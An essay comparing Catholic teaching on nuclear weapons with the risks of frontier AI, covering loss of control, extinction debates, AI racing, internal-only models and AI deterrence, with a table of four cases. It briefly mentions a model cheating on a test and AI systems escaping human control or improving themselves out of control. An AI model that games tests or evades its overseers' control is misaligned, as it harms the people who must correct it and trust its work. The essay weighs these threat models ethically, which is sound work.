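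Some researchers doubt that advanced AI will lead to human extinction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. Even a highly capable program cannot shut down a power grid unless somebody connects it to the grid. They expect companies, hospitals and governments to adopt AI over decades, as factories adopted electricity, which would leave time to add safeguards and correct mistakes. In the same year, three researchers at RAND, an American research institute, examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, an engineered disease or deliberate heating of the climate. They could not rule it out, but they thought it would be immensely difficult because people are numerous, adaptable and spread over the planet.

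Narayanan and Kapoor are persuasive about hospitals but less so about AI companies, which can use a new model on the day they finish training it. The RAND study leaves out another kind of existential catastrophe, in which people survive but permanently lose power over their future.

The evidence strongly supports the claim that developers cannot guarantee control of their systems. It does not show that losing control would kill everyone, which is still disputed. The third premise is therefore true if it means that the effects of some AI may escape human control, but uncertain if it means that those effects may destroy humanity.

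### Forecasts and what people saw at Hiroshima

A critic can object that the Church judged nuclear weapons after two cities had burned, whereas nobody has seen an AI destroy a city. The Church's main judgements came before the Pontifical Academy discussed models of nuclear winter, so the fact that Catholics took those models seriously does not answer the objection.

Catholic leaders have warned of nuclear dangers before they occurred. Pius XII warned of a catastrophe for the planet in 1943, two years before anyone exploded an atomic bomb. In 1983 the American bishops opposed any first use of nuclear weapons because they expected escalation, though no nuclear war had ever escalated. Any judgement about a war with thousands of warheads is still a forecast, because no such war has been fought.

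Hiroshima gave forecasters of nuclear war evidence that AI researchers lack. They could estimate much of the damage from a thousand warheads by multiplying the damage from one. Researchers cannot extrapolate in the same way from a model that cheats on a test to a catastrophe. To cause one, the model would also have to gain access to something dangerous, keep people from stopping it, and do harm on a scale that no AI system has come near. Some of those steps may be easy, but nobody has seen one lead to the next. A Catholic should therefore be less confident in the forecast about AI than in the one about nuclear war, but can still consider the danger serious.

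Waiting for an AI Hiroshima would also repeat a mistake. The laureates wrote that when scientists were first developing nuclear weapons, the world had a chance to avoid living in permanent fear, and added, "We failed." Pius XII stated his control test nine years after Hiroshima, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb. The Vatican's 2025 note is more patient, saying in §110 that the effects of AI are not always predictable at first and that society should respond as they become clearer. This is good advice about essay-marking software, which a school can stop using, but it fails for any harm that cannot be reversed.

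### Benefits, companies and counting

Even if AI shares the relevant features, it may differ from nuclear weapons in ways that call for a different judgement. The largest difference is that AI does a great deal of good. Delaying AI research might deprive people of medicines, while rejecting nuclear weapons would not.

Suppose that a powerful but poorly understood model would save a million lives a year by speeding up medical research, and that making it safe would take five more years. If we waited, five million people would die whom the model could have saved. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 0.06 per cent risk of killing everyone would also mean about five million deaths on average.

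Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that people lose control of the model and a 1 per cent chance that this leads to extinction. The combined risk is 0.1 per cent, or 8.3 million lives on average, and waiting is the better choice. If the chance of losing control is 1 per cent, the average loss falls to 830,000 lives, and going ahead is the better choice.

These calculations leave out future generations and assume that five years of work would remove the risk. If the work only halved the risk, even the 0.1 per cent figure would not justify the delay. Catholic moralists do not decide everything by adding up lives, but the principle of proportion requires some comparison of this kind where nobody intends the harm. Moralists judging nuclear deterrence never had to weigh benefits such as cures for cancer.

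Most of AI's benefits come from systems that people can control. A judgement against uncontrollable systems would not apply to today's diagnostic software, just as the judgement against nuclear weapons did not apply to radiotherapy. In its note, the Vatican asks people to evaluate "individual applications of AI in particular contexts", and a Catholic might cite this against any general rule. That objection holds as long as people choose the application, but a system beyond its makers' control might do things that nobody chose.

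The judgement is stricter for AI because companies build it. John Paul II and the bishops tolerated deterrence partly because a government has a duty to protect its people. A company that endangers strangers to stay in business cannot cite a comparable duty.

The difficulty of verifying promises about AI affects the judgements differently. It is no reason to approve of a dangerous practice, and the Catechism warns against biological weapons, which are just as easy to hide. But conditional acceptance depends on somebody checking whether those responsible are keeping the conditions, so it is not available if nobody can check. The question remains open, and Pugwash, an organisation of scientists that has worked on nuclear danger since 1957, put it on the agenda of its *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* in July 2026. The 20 specialists there discussed, among other things, what experience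 with weapons of mass destruction offers to the governance of AI and how AI might help to verify disarmament.

### Catholic scholars on the comparison

Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, has been making a version of the comparison for more than a decade. In *Pope Francis, the Encyclical Laudato Si, Ethics, and Existential Risk*, Green (2015) read the encyclical on the environment as a document about global catastrophe. He accepted that technology had greatly benefited humanity, but argued that it had also given people enough power to make such catastrophes a serious threat. He argued that the Church had to protect humanity from them and work with anyone willing to help.

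The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *The new Pope has Strong Opinions About AI. Good* recalls a 2018 interview in which Green said that the Church had generally been very positive about technology. As humans became more powerful, though, it "felt like it has to say no to more things", including nuclear weapons. For Green, power matters more than the kind of object. This fits the second premise well and explains why a Church that admires science might still refuse some of its products. It does not explain which ones, since the page also gives birth control as an example, which many people who fear AI would accept.

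Green became more specific in 2026, warning in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Catholic Expert Backs Anthropic's Call to Slow Advanced AI Development* that AI able to program itself "could spiral out of control" and create unfriendly versions of itself. Yet when asked at the July webinar what lawmakers should do, he began with child protection, deepfakes and education. He agreed that a nuclear disaster would be a very big regret, and did not mention self-improving AI in that answer. He also said that the Church prefers to set out ethical principles and let people who know the subject apply them.

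Maryann Cusimano Love focuses the comparison more on war. In *Catholic professor discusses Pope Leo's peace efforts* (Arnold, 2026), she said that AI makes nuclear disarmament more urgent and called for slowing AI's integration, particularly into military systems, "until we can be sure" that it is safe. She also wanted companies to tell the public about their systems' weaknesses. Such disclosure would help with conditional acceptance, which requires information beyond a company's own marketing.

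An argument against the comparison can draw on Powers's 2018 article, although it does not discuss AI. He describes the acceptance of deterrence as "a function of context, not time". Francis could look back on 35 years of what governments had done under that acceptance, but no comparable record exists for frontier AI. Powers also thinks that Catholics have never developed an ethic of disarmament as sophisticated as their ethic of deterrence. In a December 2025 essay for the University of Notre Dame, he asked them to imagine the short- and medium-term steps toward a world without nuclear weapons. A critic could argue that if the nuclear teaching is still unfinished, Catholics should be slow to apply it to AI.

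The critic can add that Leo did not ask for AI to be abolished. *AI needs to be disarmed*, a commentary on the encyclical, interprets him as wanting robust regulation so that AI serves the common good, not an end to its development. On this reading, condemning the possession of advanced AI would turn his metaphor of disarmament into a rule he never made.

Green is right that the moral reasons apply beyond weapons, and Powers gives good grounds for thinking that we need the facts before reaching a verdict. These positions are compatible, and together they suggest applying the Church's three judgements to particular practices, since AI as a whole is too varied for a single verdict.

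### Four cases

Pius XII's control test concerns the use of weapons, so it must be adapted to cover anyone who trains, runs or releases an AI system whose effects could escape human control entirely. The other two judgements, conditional acceptance and the condemnation of possession, need no change. No pope has applied any of the three to frontier AI, so applying them here extends Church teaching.

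| Case | Control test | Conditional acceptance | Condemnation of possession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model its makers may be unable to control | Wrong if there is a serious chance of vast harm | Fails, because a pause would not cause anything worse | Wrong, as making what nobody should have |
| Keeping such a model for internal use only | Depends on whether it is running and what it can reach | Possible for safety research, with a deadline and outside inspectors | Wrong while it runs, less clear for a stored copy |
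| A state building AI to deter a rival | Depends on what the state threatens to do | Possible in principle, but balance would be hard to keep | Wrong |
| A company racing so that a careful developer leads | Depends on the model, whatever the motive | Fails as long as the aim is to lead | Wrong only if the model may be uncontrollable |

The results differ because the control test depends only on effects, while conditional acceptance also depends on purposes and alternatives. The condemnation of possession is the strictest because possession carries a constant risk even when the owner has good reasons and does nothing.

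A government can build a bomb without ever exploding it, but an AI model already acts during training and testing, when engineers let it write and run programs. Making a model is therefore much harder to separate from using it, so Pius XII's control test can apply to training. The harder problem is that he did not say how likely an escape from control has to be. Fallout from a large ground explosion is certain to spread, while a new model might turn out to be perfectly obedient.

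In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, puts the burden of proof on the builders. He calls the prospect of building uncontrollable systems "morally unacceptable". Before anyone develops superintelligence, he wants public consent and a "broad, verified scientific consensus" that people can build it safely and controllably. The American bishops similarly asked defenders of limited nuclear war to prove that it would stay limited. This is a sensible rule where a mistake could be permanent. But scientists can hardly reach a consensus about systems nobody has built, so they would have to work up from smaller models and stop when the results became alarming.

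The Church's conditional acceptance of nuclear deterrence does little to justify continued AI development. If a developer pauses, its customers keep the models they already have. To claim that pausing would lead to something worse, the developer has to point to a rival, which is the same argument a company makes for racing.

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep their strongest future models for internal use. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* (Faisal, 2026) lists the alternatives as narrower products with limited outside access, or an end to training more powerful models. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

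A model on a disconnected disk is a file that cannot go off as a stored warhead can, and the main danger is that somebody steals it. A company could also delete a model in an afternoon, whereas dismantling a warhead safely takes years, so most of the excuse for disarming slowly does not apply to AI.

The best reason for not deleting the model is to find out why it is hard to control. Conditional acceptance fits this use best. The company would run the model only on isolated machines and only for that research, let outside inspectors watch, and delete it by a fixed date. The most likely failure is that the purpose expands. A company that has a model with brilliant programming skills will want to use it to help build the next model, and it would then be driving the AI race without the public's knowledge.

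In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. As AI and Faith describes it, a state that tries to gain a monopoly on power through AI can expect its rivals to retaliate, for example with cyberattacks that disable the project. Because the threat is to computers, the argument against intending to kill civilians applies to it much less readily than to a missile aimed at Moscow.

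A cyberattack on a data centre may not pass the control test. In 2017 Russian military hackers released a program called NotPetya against Ukraine. It spread around the world within hours, crippled the shipping company Maersk, and caused damage that the American government estimated at about $10 billion. An attack on a data centre could spread beyond its target in the same way, and if it failed, the state behind it might bomb the data centre instead.

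John Paul II accepted deterrence based on balance, which governments could judge at least partly by counting missiles. Nobody can measure how close a laboratory is to a breakthrough in the same way, so each side would have a reason to strike early on a rumour. Threats of sabotage could also destroy the trust that a treaty needs. The theologian Margaret Pfeil quotes the Holy See's 1997 statement that nuclear deterrence "prevents genuine nuclear disarmament", and AI deterrence might block an agreement in the same way. AI and Faith's essay raises international cooperation as an alternative, but a treaty would still leave questions about the use of force. Powers asks whether a world without nuclear weapons would need rules for intervening against a state that secretly rebuilt them. The same question would arise under an AI treaty if a state hid a data centre.

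Anthropic has defended building frontier models on roughly the grounds that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the front. This argument deserves serious consideration because a company that drops out loses its influence over laws and industry practices, and its customers may move to a less careful rival.

But a careful company's presence also makes everyone hurry. Suppose a careless company, working alone, would build a system with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. A careful company then joins the race and has an even chance of winning. Its system would carry a 5 per cent risk, but the careless company's system, now rushed, would carry a 16 per cent risk. The average is 10.5 per cent, slightly worse than if the careful company had stayed out. If rushing raises the careless company's risk only to 12 per cent, the average is 8.5 per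 cent, and joining has reduced the danger. Nobody knows which figures are closer to the truth, and Cusimano Love points out that the companies have a conflict of interest, since they profit from the products they are judging.

A speaker on the podcast Catholic Futurist saw good people compromising under this kind of pressure. They make an effort they would rather not make because they calculate that they will otherwise lose out in the long term. Their calculation could be wrong even if it is sincere.

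Conditional acceptance is hard to extend to the company because the American bishops forbade governments to seek nuclear superiority, and leading the AI race is a form of superiority. The company could come closer to qualifying if it aimed only to keep level with its rivals, published the results of outside inspections, and committed itself to stop at a stated level of danger even if its rivals went on, though it would then hardly be racing.
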